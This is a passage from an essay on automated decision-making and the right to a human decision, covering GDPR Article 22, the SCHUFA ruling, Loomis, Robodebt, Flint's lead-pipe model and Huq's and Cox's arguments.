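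But someone can answer for a decision without having made it. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions she never saw, and a law could make a named official responsible for everything a benefits program does. This works only if the official can understand the program and stop it. Otherwise she just takes the blame, and the claimant still gets no explanation.

### Advice from machines, and machines that explain themselves

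Many of these arguments assume that machines can't properly explain their decisions. The table shows how each argument would fare if machines could state all the considerations that actually produced their decisions, and whether the argument requires people to decide without a machine's advice.

| Argument | Must a person decide without advice? | Would it survive full and true reasons? |
|---|---|---|
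| Role-reversibility | No | Yes, since a machine that explains itself still can't go to prison |
| Mercy | No | Yes, if mercy goes beyond what any reasons require |
| Reserve of humanity | No | In part: the objection from empathy would remain |
| Dignity, as Leo XIV presents it | No | Yes, since a tool that explains itself is still a tool |
| Moral perception | No, but advice could do real harm | Largely, since reasons don't replace a meeting |
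| Moral judgment | No | Only if sound moral reasons need someone to experience them |
| Answerability | No | In part: the machine could explain but not take the blame |

None of them directly supports a rule requiring unassisted judgment. Ponce Solé says outright that officials may use AI to support any decision, so his version of the reserve of humanity is weaker than Pedraza Córdoba's, which rules out such systems altogether.

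These arguments all require that the person really decides, which a final-say rule can't guarantee. A juror who adopts a chatbot's verdict is still vulnerable to the law, but her vulnerability no longer affects the judgment. Van Grunsven uses legal scholar Andrea Roth's phrase "false humanization" for the mistaken belief that any human involvement is enough protection. She therefore doubts the EU AI Act's assurance that humans will still make the final decision in court. If a judge reads a "high risk" label before the defendant walks in, it may shape what she sees. As with jurors, it would help if she recorded her own view before reading the label.

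Whether a machine can give its true reasons matters most to an objection that Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes to AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He rejects the argument from role-reversibility, but still thinks AI judges are undesirable because a valid judgment has to rest on a legal rationale. Even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would do so through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. He believes that AI systems are by their nature incapable of basing a decision on a legal rationale. If he is wrong, and a machine could decide for the reasons it stated, this objection would no longer apply, and its decisions would be better explained than those of a jury, which usually gives no reasons.

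The arguments from role-reversibility and mercy still hold because they don't depend on the quality of the decision. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez call role-reversibility a *deontic* reason, one based on duty rather than results, so it would apply even if machines were better by every utilitarian measure. But if human judges got 10 cases in 100 wrong and a machine only 4, keeping the human judges would mean six more wrong decisions in every hundred. The law professor Aziz Huq raises this kind of objection to any general right to a human decision.

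Letting people choose to have a machine decide could reduce that drawback, just as American defendants can often give up their right to a jury. This makes sense if institutions owe the human decision-maker to the individual. The choice is harder to justify on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's account, in which judging one another is part of how citizens govern themselves, because the defendant would be giving up something that belongs partly to everyone else.

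## Laws that limit decisions made by machines alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits companies and public bodies from leaving a serious decision about someone entirely to software, but allows it if that person explicitly agrees. The article covers decisions about loans, jobs, benefits and much else. It does not apply if a human plays a real part in the decision, and much of the argument about it concerns what counts as a real part.

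### From a French law to Article 22

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978 with two rules about automated profiles. Courts could not base a judgment about someone's behavior even partly on a computer's profile of that person. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile when judging someone's behavior, but could not rely on it alone.

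A French judge who gave an automated profile any weight would have broken the law, while a benefits official could rely heavily on one as long as she also considered something else. Judges therefore had to decide without this one kind of help. French law still treats courts more strictly than other decision-makers.

The EU adopted only the weaker rule, in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. The article gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their work or creditworthiness. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had explained in 1992 that software's results look objective and that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight. The rule fits poorly with this concern about automation bias, because it stops applying once a human takes part.

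Directives take effect through national laws, and countries interpreted this one differently. British law let organizations leave decisions about people entirely to software unless those people objected in writing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the German version didn't cover a credit score if a person at the lender still made the final decision. Few other cases reached the courts.

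The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. The directive's rule covered a decision only if the software evaluated someone's personal characteristics. Article 22 of the GDPR dropped that condition, added explicit consent as an exception, and made human intervention a minimum safeguard.

### What Article 22 requires

The article entitles people to be spared any decision that rests "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as her health or reliability.

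The regulation never defines a *decision*. A letter refusing a benefit is clearly one, but the claim may first pass through several other stages, such as a fraud score, a place in a queue and a recommendation. If only the last stage counts as a decision, an organization can assign a person to that stage and leave all the earlier ones to software.

A decision can count as *solely* automated even if a human was involved. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in April 2023 to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than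 a symbolic act, because Uber hadn't shown what the staff assessed or what qualified them to do it.

A *legal effect* changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an agency ends a housing benefit or a border authority refuses entry. A *similarly significant* effect is harder to define. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The 2018 guidelines add decisions that affect access to health care or education. Under the guidelines, most targeted advertising does not qualify, though an advertisement for high-interest loans aimed at someone in financial trouble might.

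Even when a decision meets all these conditions, an organization may automate it in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract.
- A law authorizes it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the decision, that law must set the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity.

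For years lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people have to claim. In the earlier example of 1,000 refused benefit claims, a ban would have made all the refusals unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, whereas a right to object would have left the 940 uncontested refusals lawful.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU Court of Justice settled that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavorable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and how scoring works in general, but treated how it weighted the data as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

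The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every loan application from consumers with low scores. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

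Its main reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted, the woman would have had to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while the agency that had one owed her nothing. This reasoning closes that gap, but it also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be a prohibited decision when sent to one bank but only information when sent to another. The agency may not know how each bank uses the score and can't easily control it.

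In February 2025 the court explained what people can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court held to mean an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, since hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that a company might tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

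Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't rule out disclosure in advance.

### One loan application

Suppose Maria applies online to a bank for an €8,000 loan to buy a used car. A credit agency scores her at 58 out of 100. The bank's software rejects everyone below 60, and ten seconds later she reads that the bank can't offer her the loan.

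The refusal is a decision, nobody at the bank looked at her application, and an automatic refusal of online credit is one of the regulation's examples of a significant effect. The bank therefore needs an exception. It might argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but regulators read "necessary" narrowly, and banks can lend without automation. If it relies on her consent, the consent must be free, which is doubtful if she had no other way to apply.

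If the bank has a valid exception, Maria can ask for a person to review her case. She might explain that the unpaid phone bill on her record belongs to a previous tenant. After the Austrian ruling, she could also expect an explanation such as "without this unpaid bill your score would have been 64, and we would have accepted you." This would be more useful to her than the formula, because she would learn which record to dispute.

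If the bank draws strongly on the agency's score, the agency needs its own exception. It has no contract with Maria, but it could argue that her contract with the bank is enough, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning any organization that decides how to use the data. If that argument failed, the agency would probably need to rely on a national law. Germany has a statute on scoring, but the court that referred the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that the statute met the GDPR's requirements.

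Much depends on what the bank's employees do with low scores.

| What happens to 100 applicants who score below 60 | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? | Is the agency's score itself a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects all 100 | Yes | Yes |
| An employee approves all 100 rejections without opening a file | Yes, since her involvement isn't meaningful | Yes |
| An employee reads each file and rejects 98 | Probably not | Probably, since the bank still draws strongly on the score |
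| An employee weighs the score against payslips and rent, and rejects 60 | No | Probably not |

The third row shows how SCHUFA extended the law. The employee does her job properly, but the score still determines the outcome in nearly every case, so the agency can't claim that she really made the decision. But the 98 rejections may also be right. If the score is very accurate, a careful employee will agree with it most of the time, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether she agreed with the score or just deferred to it.

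Maria also has newer rights that, unlike those in Article 22, don't require a decision to be "solely" automated. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from November 20, 2026, borrowers can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing.

### Other ways to draw the line

Germany restricts automation according to the kind of judgment a decision needs. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an agency may issue an official decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion or comparable room for assessment. With that permission, a computer may calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it may not decide whether to waive the fee for someone in financial hardship. The rule resembles the Spanish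 reserve of humanity, but German lawmakers wrote it into a statute.

An agency can apply this test before it builds anything, just by reading the law it will carry out, and nobody has to find out later how much attention an official paid. But section 35a has limits that its wording doesn't suggest. The German parliament can set it aside for a particular program by passing another law. The separate code for social benefits also permits full automation where nothing about the case calls for an official, and it doesn't exclude discretionary decisions, so the claimants with the most at stake have weaker protection. Agencies that automate must at least consider relevant facts a person raises that the software would have missed.

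In the case of Eric Loomis, Wisconsin's Supreme Court limited how much weight a judge may give a machine's advice. Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit new crimes. The program rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis couldn't examine how the program weighed his answers, because its maker treated that as a trade secret.

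In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the "determinative" factor. Reports that contain the scores must also warn judges, among other things, that the tool relies on data about groups and that some studies had found it more likely to rate minority offenders as high risk.

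Only the judge can know whether a score was determinative, and even she may not. Loomis's judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. In a close case any factor can decide the sentence, including the score, so a judge who follows the rule strictly would have to ignore the score when she is most unsure. The SCHUFA test is easier to apply because it depends on a pattern across many decisions. A court could similarly check how often a judge's sentences depart from the scores, but *Loomis* doesn't require it.

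EU law wouldn't have treated this sentence as solely automated, because a judge considered it. (A separate directive, with a rule similar to Article 22, covers police and criminal courts.) The French rule of 1978 might well have barred the sentence, because the judge based his assessment partly on an automated profile.

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, reserves certain decisions for the judge when courts use AI. The judge must make every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the ruling. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organizing courts, simplifying judicial work and handling related administration.

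This covers almost everything that makes judging difficult, so a court couldn't let a program decide whether a witness was credible and then have the judge sign the ruling. But the article reserves decisions and doesn't clearly forbid advice. Suppose a judge asks a program to reduce 3,000 pages of evidence to a 20-page summary. Legally, she still assesses the evidence, even though the program selected what she reads. Whether that complies with Article 15 depends on how much of the original she checks, and the text sets no standard for this. Italy's rule is better at stopping a court from openly handing a decision to a program than at stopping a judge from drifting into agreement with one.

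### Robodebt

The best-known example of what these laws aim to prevent is the Australian program that became known as Robodebt. Welfare payments in Australia depended on what people earned each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared those payments with annual income from the tax office. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence explaining the difference, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

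For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while claiming. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400, she appears to owe A$300 for each of those fortnights, or A$3,900 in all, although she owes nothing.

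Staff used to check such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records, and handled about 20,000 a year. After the process moved online in 2016, the government sent up to 20,000 letters a week. People had to find payslips, sometimes several years old, to prove they owed nothing.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, canceled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving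 debt notices.

Australia has no equivalent of Article 22. Such a law would probably have covered the online version of Robodebt, because a demand for repayment has legal effects and for many debts nobody checked the calculation before the notice went out.

The government would then have relied on the exception for decisions that a law authorizes, since Australian law did let computer programs make social security decisions. Under Article 22, such a law must also contain suitable safeguards, and a European court could have found that requiring people to search for old payslips was not a suitable safeguard. People would also have had a right to an explanation. If they had been told that the government divided their yearly income by 26, anyone who had worked for only part of the year could have seen the mistake at once. A data protection authority could also have banned the processing without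 waiting for each person to complain.

But Australia already had rules that should have stopped the scheme. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but officials went ahead anyway. People could appeal to a tribunal, and in March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed the ruling to a higher body nor changed its practice. Averaging continued until November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

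A human official wouldn't necessarily have made the debts correct, because the fault lay in the rule that the system applied. Staff worked on the cases in the program's early phase, and averaging produced false debts then too. An official who understood the instructions, opened every file and applied the average would have satisfied Article 22, but the student would still have faced a demand for A$3,900.

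Article 22's requirement for meaningful human involvement would probably have made Robodebt smaller and exposed it sooner. Staff who had to consider each file couldn't have sent out 20,000 letters a week, and some might have noticed that the results made no sense. But the requirement might not have prevented the scheme. In the Netherlands, a program picked out applicants for closer checks and tax officials made the decisions, yet the officials wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, partly in years when Article 22 was in force.

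### Britain's replacement and the EU's proposal

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, removes the general ban. An organization may now make significant decisions by software alone on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A restriction like the old one still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

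For most decisions, Britain has moved from a ban with exceptions to human review on request. A British bank could use software to reject Maria without showing that automation was necessary or that she had consented, as long as she could have a person look at her case afterward. Banks gain speed and certainty, and a customer who complains loses little. The change hurts people who don't complain, perhaps because they assume the computer was right.

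The Act improves on Article 22 in one respect, by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Organizations must consider how far profiling produced the decision when they judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful. Ministers could later tighten or loosen this test through regulations.

The EU is considering a smaller change to Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would have reworded Article 22 to state that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in certain cases, and the article would no longer have been worded as a right. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this turned a prohibition into a conditional permission. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian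 workers' interests in Brussels, also saw it as a move away from the general ban.

The change in wording matters less than it appears to, because a ban with three exceptions would allow the same decisions as a permission limited to those three cases. Critics can reply that courts tend to read exceptions narrowly, and that people who have a right are in a stronger position than people who merely benefit from a rule.

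The bigger change in the Commission's text was that automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would answer the objection that automation isn't necessary for lending because banks once lent money without computers. There is a good argument for the change, since a strict reading of "necessary" leaves the contract exception covering almost nothing. But if the availability of a human no longer counts against a bank, it isn't obvious what "necessary" would still rule out.

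The first compromise draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the amendment to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A third compromise text from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), took up the amendment again but restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. According to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), this preserves the prohibition in principle from SCHUFA. The May text also moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but doesn't bind them. The recital adds that an organization with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

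Barczentewicz, whose research center had urged the EU to loosen the GDPR, regrets the loss of what he considers the Commission's most useful clarification. He also objects that the text would let the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, set the criteria for decisions based on profiling. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a June note to member governments' ambassadors, records that many governments had repeatedly criticized the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights. For Article 22, such an assessment might have estimated how many decisions would no longer involve a person.

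On October 21, 2026, the ambassadors agreed the Council's position for negotiations with the European Parliament. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides must then negotiate a final text (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which this timetable rules out.

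The EU has already changed a different law, the AI Act, under the same "Digital Omnibus" label. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the amendment that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, while the part about data protection is still only a proposal. The postponed rules include the requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and must now comply from December 2027. Article 22 remains in force as the EU adopted it in 2016, so Maria's bank still needs a contract that makes automation necessary, a law that authorizes it or her explicit consent.

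## The case for the better decision, human or machine

Article 22 rests on the idea that people lose something when software alone decides about them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the fullest statement of the better-decision argument, Aziz Huq tests four accounts of that loss and concludes that none justifies a general right to a human decision. He is mainly concerned with governments that use machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in past data. He has in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers, with good records for the software to learn from, such as those on welfare claims and bail.

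People already shape every such program by choosing its goal and its data. Huq therefore takes the right to a human decision to apply after the program has classified someone, and asks why that moment should matter so much.

### Accuracy and the chance to be heard

Huq reads the evidence as mostly showing that machines get more cases right than humans on tasks both can do, which undercuts the simplest reason to want a human decision. He adds that American law promises people a process with an acceptable error rate, not a correct result in every case. Courts convict some innocent people even when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. On this view, a mistake doesn't by itself show that the system wronged anyone.

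The second ground Huq considers is that the person affected has an interest in taking part. Some people value this for its own sake, because a hearing treats them with dignity. Huq replies that a hurried hearing can be humiliating. A powerful stranger discusses the claimant's failings, perhaps in public, and may dislike her. A machine at least doesn't judge her in that sense. She might also hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy, so Huq doesn't see how it could support a right to a human decision.

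Taking part may also correct mistakes. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but objects that a right to human review would also help the "Elizabeth Taylors", his name for people whom the machine had correctly refused.

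Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50 claimants, 40 appeal, as do 200 of the 950 who were rightly refused. If the reviewing officials get 80% of appeals right, they correct 32 mistakes and make 40 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 58. If only 40 of the rightly refused claimants had appealed, the officials would have made eight new mistakes, and the total would have fallen to 26. Huq expects wealth and education to predict who appeals better than the merits do. He may be right, but the example shows that his conclusion depends on facts that differ between agencies. The example also counts wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equally, though losing a home is usually worse for a family than one undeserved payment is for an agency. Huq answers that the payment could have gone to someone in need.

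He also points to American judges, who regained discretion in 2005 when the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing grid advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq would rather correct the data or the program, which helps everyone with the same problem, than have officials help one claimant at a time.

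### Reasons, statistics and power

The third ground is that officials must have reasons for what they do to people, so a machine that can't give any seems unfit to decide. Huq points out that governments often act without stating reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A program's designers also had reasons for choosing its goal and data, although they made those choices long before a claimant applied.

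A related complaint is that machines judge people by statistics about others. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. If the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. The difference matters for punishment because if courts convicted people for belonging to a group, obeying the law would not protect them, and the threat of punishment would no longer deter them. Huq accepts this but thinks it matters little for predictions such as those in bail decisions. Machines can also use evidence about individuals, and he regards deterrence as the state's interest, so its loss gives the individual no complaint.

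The fourth ground is harm beyond the case at hand. Automation makes it easier for a state to use its power, which is worrying when that power is a drone strike. It also favors governments and companies that hold a lot of data, encourages officials to trust machines too much, and may stop judges from developing the law as they meet new cases. Huq takes most of these harms seriously, but he doubts that individuals deciding separately whether to invoke a right could do much about them. He prefers remedies such as regular audits and breaking up concentrations of power.

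### What "well calibrated" means

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality, but he leaves most of the details for later work.

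Statisticians use the word more narrowly, calling a program *calibrated* if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose a city is looking for lead water pipes, and a program gives 100 homes an 80% chance of having one and another 100 homes a 20% chance. If crews dig at all 200 and find lead at 80 homes in the first group and 20 in the second, the program is perfectly calibrated. A program that gives all 200 homes a 50% chance is also perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them have lead, but it doesn't help crews decide where to dig first. If they had time for only 100 digs, they would find lead at 80 homes using the first program and about 50 using the second.

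Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose a court uses a program that is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 100 people, and detains every defendant whose estimated risk of committing another crime is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 60% risk, whom the court detains | 80 | 20 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk, whom the court releases | 20 | 80 |
| Defendants who would not have committed another crime | 48 | 72 |
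| Of these, the number detained | 32 (67%) | 8 (11%) |

A harmless defendant in group A is six times as likely to go to jail as one in group B, although a given score indicates the same risk in both groups. Researchers have proved that, except in special cases, no method can equalize all the common measures of error when the groups' rates of reoffending differ. Huq notes that this limit also applies to human judges. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and a right to good calibration doesn't determine the choice.

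### The pipes in Flint

Huq mentions the search for lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, as an example of public anxiety about machines. After lead contaminated its drinking water, the city had to replace its lead pipes, but its records of their locations had gaps and errors. Researchers built a model to predict which homes had lead pipes. According to Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019), crews used the model to choose more than 8,000 homes, and 70% of those needed new pipes.

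In 2018 the city hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, which stopped using the model. The Atlantic broke the story in January 2019, and Route Fifty ran the same article as *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). By mid-December 2018, crews had explored 10,531 properties and found lead pipes at 1,567, or 15%, according to figures from The Atlantic quoted in WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*. At the earlier rate, they would have found as many in about 2,240 digs.

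Accounts differ on why the model fell out of use. WIRED reports that AECOM's project lead told the city council that his team was offered only a "heat map" of likely locations. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, said in a court declaration that he had sent AECOM many emails and got no answer. Karen Weaver, the mayor at the time, told The Atlantic that residents were frustrated when the model sent crews to their neighbors' homes but not to theirs.

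The two rates don't come from a controlled experiment. Crews following a good model go to the likeliest homes first, so their hit rate should fall as they work through the list. BigDATAwire's *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020) reports that Jared Webb, who also helped build the model, rejected the idea that the city was running out of lead pipes to find. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) compared the model with the engineering firm's work and concluded that machine learning made the program significantly more efficient. They had an interest in that result, but the drop seems too large for a gradual decline to explain most of it. Flint went back to the model in early 2019.

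Huq's critics could say that the hit rate leaves out what residents wanted, since it counts a dig that finds copper as a failure even though the dig tells a worried family what their pipe is made of. But crews could dig at only so many homes a week, so each of those digs left another family waiting with a lead pipe. Flint is close to the best case for the better-decision argument because everyone agreed on the goal and digging could show whether the model was right, which is true of few decisions about people.

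### Whether people will come to prefer machines

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's analysis and adds that calls for a right to a human decision may fade. People may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision where machines do better. Huq had already suggested that what seems dehumanizing today may strike the next generation as normal. Coglianese points to eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He also thinks many people would choose a machine over waiting years for an official.

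That seems plausible for routine claims, particularly where the wait is long. But benefit claimants and defendants can't go elsewhere if they dislike the system, as eBay's shoppers can. Even if the prediction came true, the public could be wrong to let software decide who goes to prison, just as it could be wrong to prefer human judges today.

### When nobody knows what "better" is

Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that both sides have overlooked *normative uncertainty*, uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are known. A self-driving car might calculate exactly whom it will hit if it turns and whom it will hit if it doesn't, and its owner could still be unsure whether it should turn.

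Cox begins with an argument for human judges, which is that only they can properly explain their decisions. Cox says people want an *aligned explanation*, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the ones that produced it. Cox then imagines a lawsuit. Turner, a security researcher, sees an empty self-driving car speeding toward a crowded intersection. She hacks the car to make it turn, and it hits a cyclist named Primo, who sues her.

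The judge is torn between two theories. Under one, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving others. Under the other, saving the public is a complete defense. Under each theory, the answer is obvious and the opposite ruling is a serious wrong. The judge thinks the theories are equally likely to be correct, so he may as well flip a coin. But he shouldn't admit this in his opinion, since the case isn't a close one under either theory. He therefore publishes the winning theory's reasons, even though they didn't decide the case. Cox thinks the same problem arises when a judge uses a more respectable tiebreaker, such as which party can better afford the loss, or when he leans toward one theory.

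So even a conscientious judge may fail the standard that critics set for machines. This conclusion depends on candor being wrong under both theories. A judge who gave some weight to the view that courts owe the parties their real reasons might have to disclose the coin toss. Still, Cox's example makes it hard to claim that human judges reliably give aligned explanations in difficult cases, where people most want them.

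Cox then criticizes the better-decision argument. Telling people they have a right to a better decision is little comfort if nobody knows what would make it better. Cox gives two cases where it would be irrational to respond in the usual way, by picking the most plausible theory and programming the machine to follow it.

| Ruling | If the likelier theory is right | If the other theory is right |
|---|---|---|
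| Case I (51% against 49%): for the plaintiff | Acceptable | Right |
| Case I: for the defendant | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Case II (90% against 10%): for the plaintiff | Minor mistake | Right |
| Case II: for the defendant | Right | Huge mistake |

In Case I, a machine that follows only the likelier theory may rule for the defendant and run a 49% risk of being wrong, even though ruling for the plaintiff carries no risk. In Case II, it will rule for the defendant and risk a huge mistake to avoid a minor one. If the minor mistake has a weight of 1 and the huge one 100, the expected weight of error is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for ruling for the plaintiff and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for ruling for the defendant. Cox warns that mistakes under rival theories may not be measurable on the same scale, and that nobody has a general solution to this problem.

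This strengthens the complaint that machines don't treat people as individuals. Suppose a woman missed her benefit appointments because she was caring for her dying father. Her reason may be irrelevant under the theory built into the program but decisive under another plausible theory. A wise official could apply the second theory to her case, but a program built only on the first can't.

Cox would therefore ask how many cases it makes sense to settle at once, rather than whether people or machines decide better. Cox calls this the *scope of choice*. A conventional program settles thousands of cases in advance. That suits driving, where even people need fixed rules, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to think. It suits courts less well, since part of their job is to address hard cases as they arise. Cox acknowledges having no general method for choosing the scope.

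Most of this applies to programs with a fixed goal. Cox notes that engineers are working on machines that are uncertain about their objectives, act cautiously and ask people questions. Current language models can also set out several moral theories and weigh them case by case, although their developers still influence the weighing. A legislature that passes a detailed statute also applies one theory to thousands of cases. Cox's reply is strongest against a fixed program in an area where people reasonably disagree about values, such as the choice between kinds of equality in bail, and has almost no force against a program that looks for lead.

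The reply matters more now than it would have in 2020. Huq excluded decisions with an ethical element because he didn't expect machines to be able to make them in the foreseeable future. Cox observes that machines can now produce passable moral arguments and judicial opinions, so the exclusion protects judges less securely than it did.

### Doubts about combining the two

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) find two arguments for using machines far too optimistic when the decision is about a human being. The "Awful Human Argument" is that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. The "Better Together Argument" is that a person and a machine together would do better than either alone.

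Solove and Matsumi mainly object that a machine makes a different kind of decision. It gives more weight to whatever can be put into numbers, so introducing one can change what the institution is deciding. A school that uses software to choose students, for example, might gradually shift from looking for promise to looking for high predicted grades. They add that human and machine decision-making "often do not mix well", and that people tend to review a program's output poorly.

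Huq, Solove and Matsumi all distrust human review, but Huq concludes that governments should improve the machines, while Solove and Matsumi conclude that governments should be slower to use them. Both conclusions can be right, for different decisions. Flint lost nothing important by reducing its pipes to numbers, but a family court might lose something important if it reduced parents to numbers.

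### Which reservations survive

The better-decision argument works best against rules that reserve decisions for people only to avoid mistakes. If an agency requires officials to check whether claimants' incomes are below a fixed limit, and a program does this more accurately, the requirement mostly harms claimants. The same is true of credit decisions like Maria's, if the lender explains refusals and corrects its records.

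But someone has to enforce a right to a better machine, and individual challenges often bring faults to light. One person's appeal, for example, led a tribunal member to reject Robodebt's averaging. Huq allows that individual reviews may help diagnose wider problems. That is a better reason to keep them than the number of mistakes they correct, but only if the agency has to act on what they reveal.

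The argument for choosing the better decision, human or machine, has little force against the secret ballot or the unaided examination, since neither exists to produce more accurate answers. For juries, it challenges the case for independent judgment but not the rule that both sides must be able to answer the evidence. Role-reversibility also remains a reason to reserve decisions for humans, if one is willing to accept the extra mistakes.

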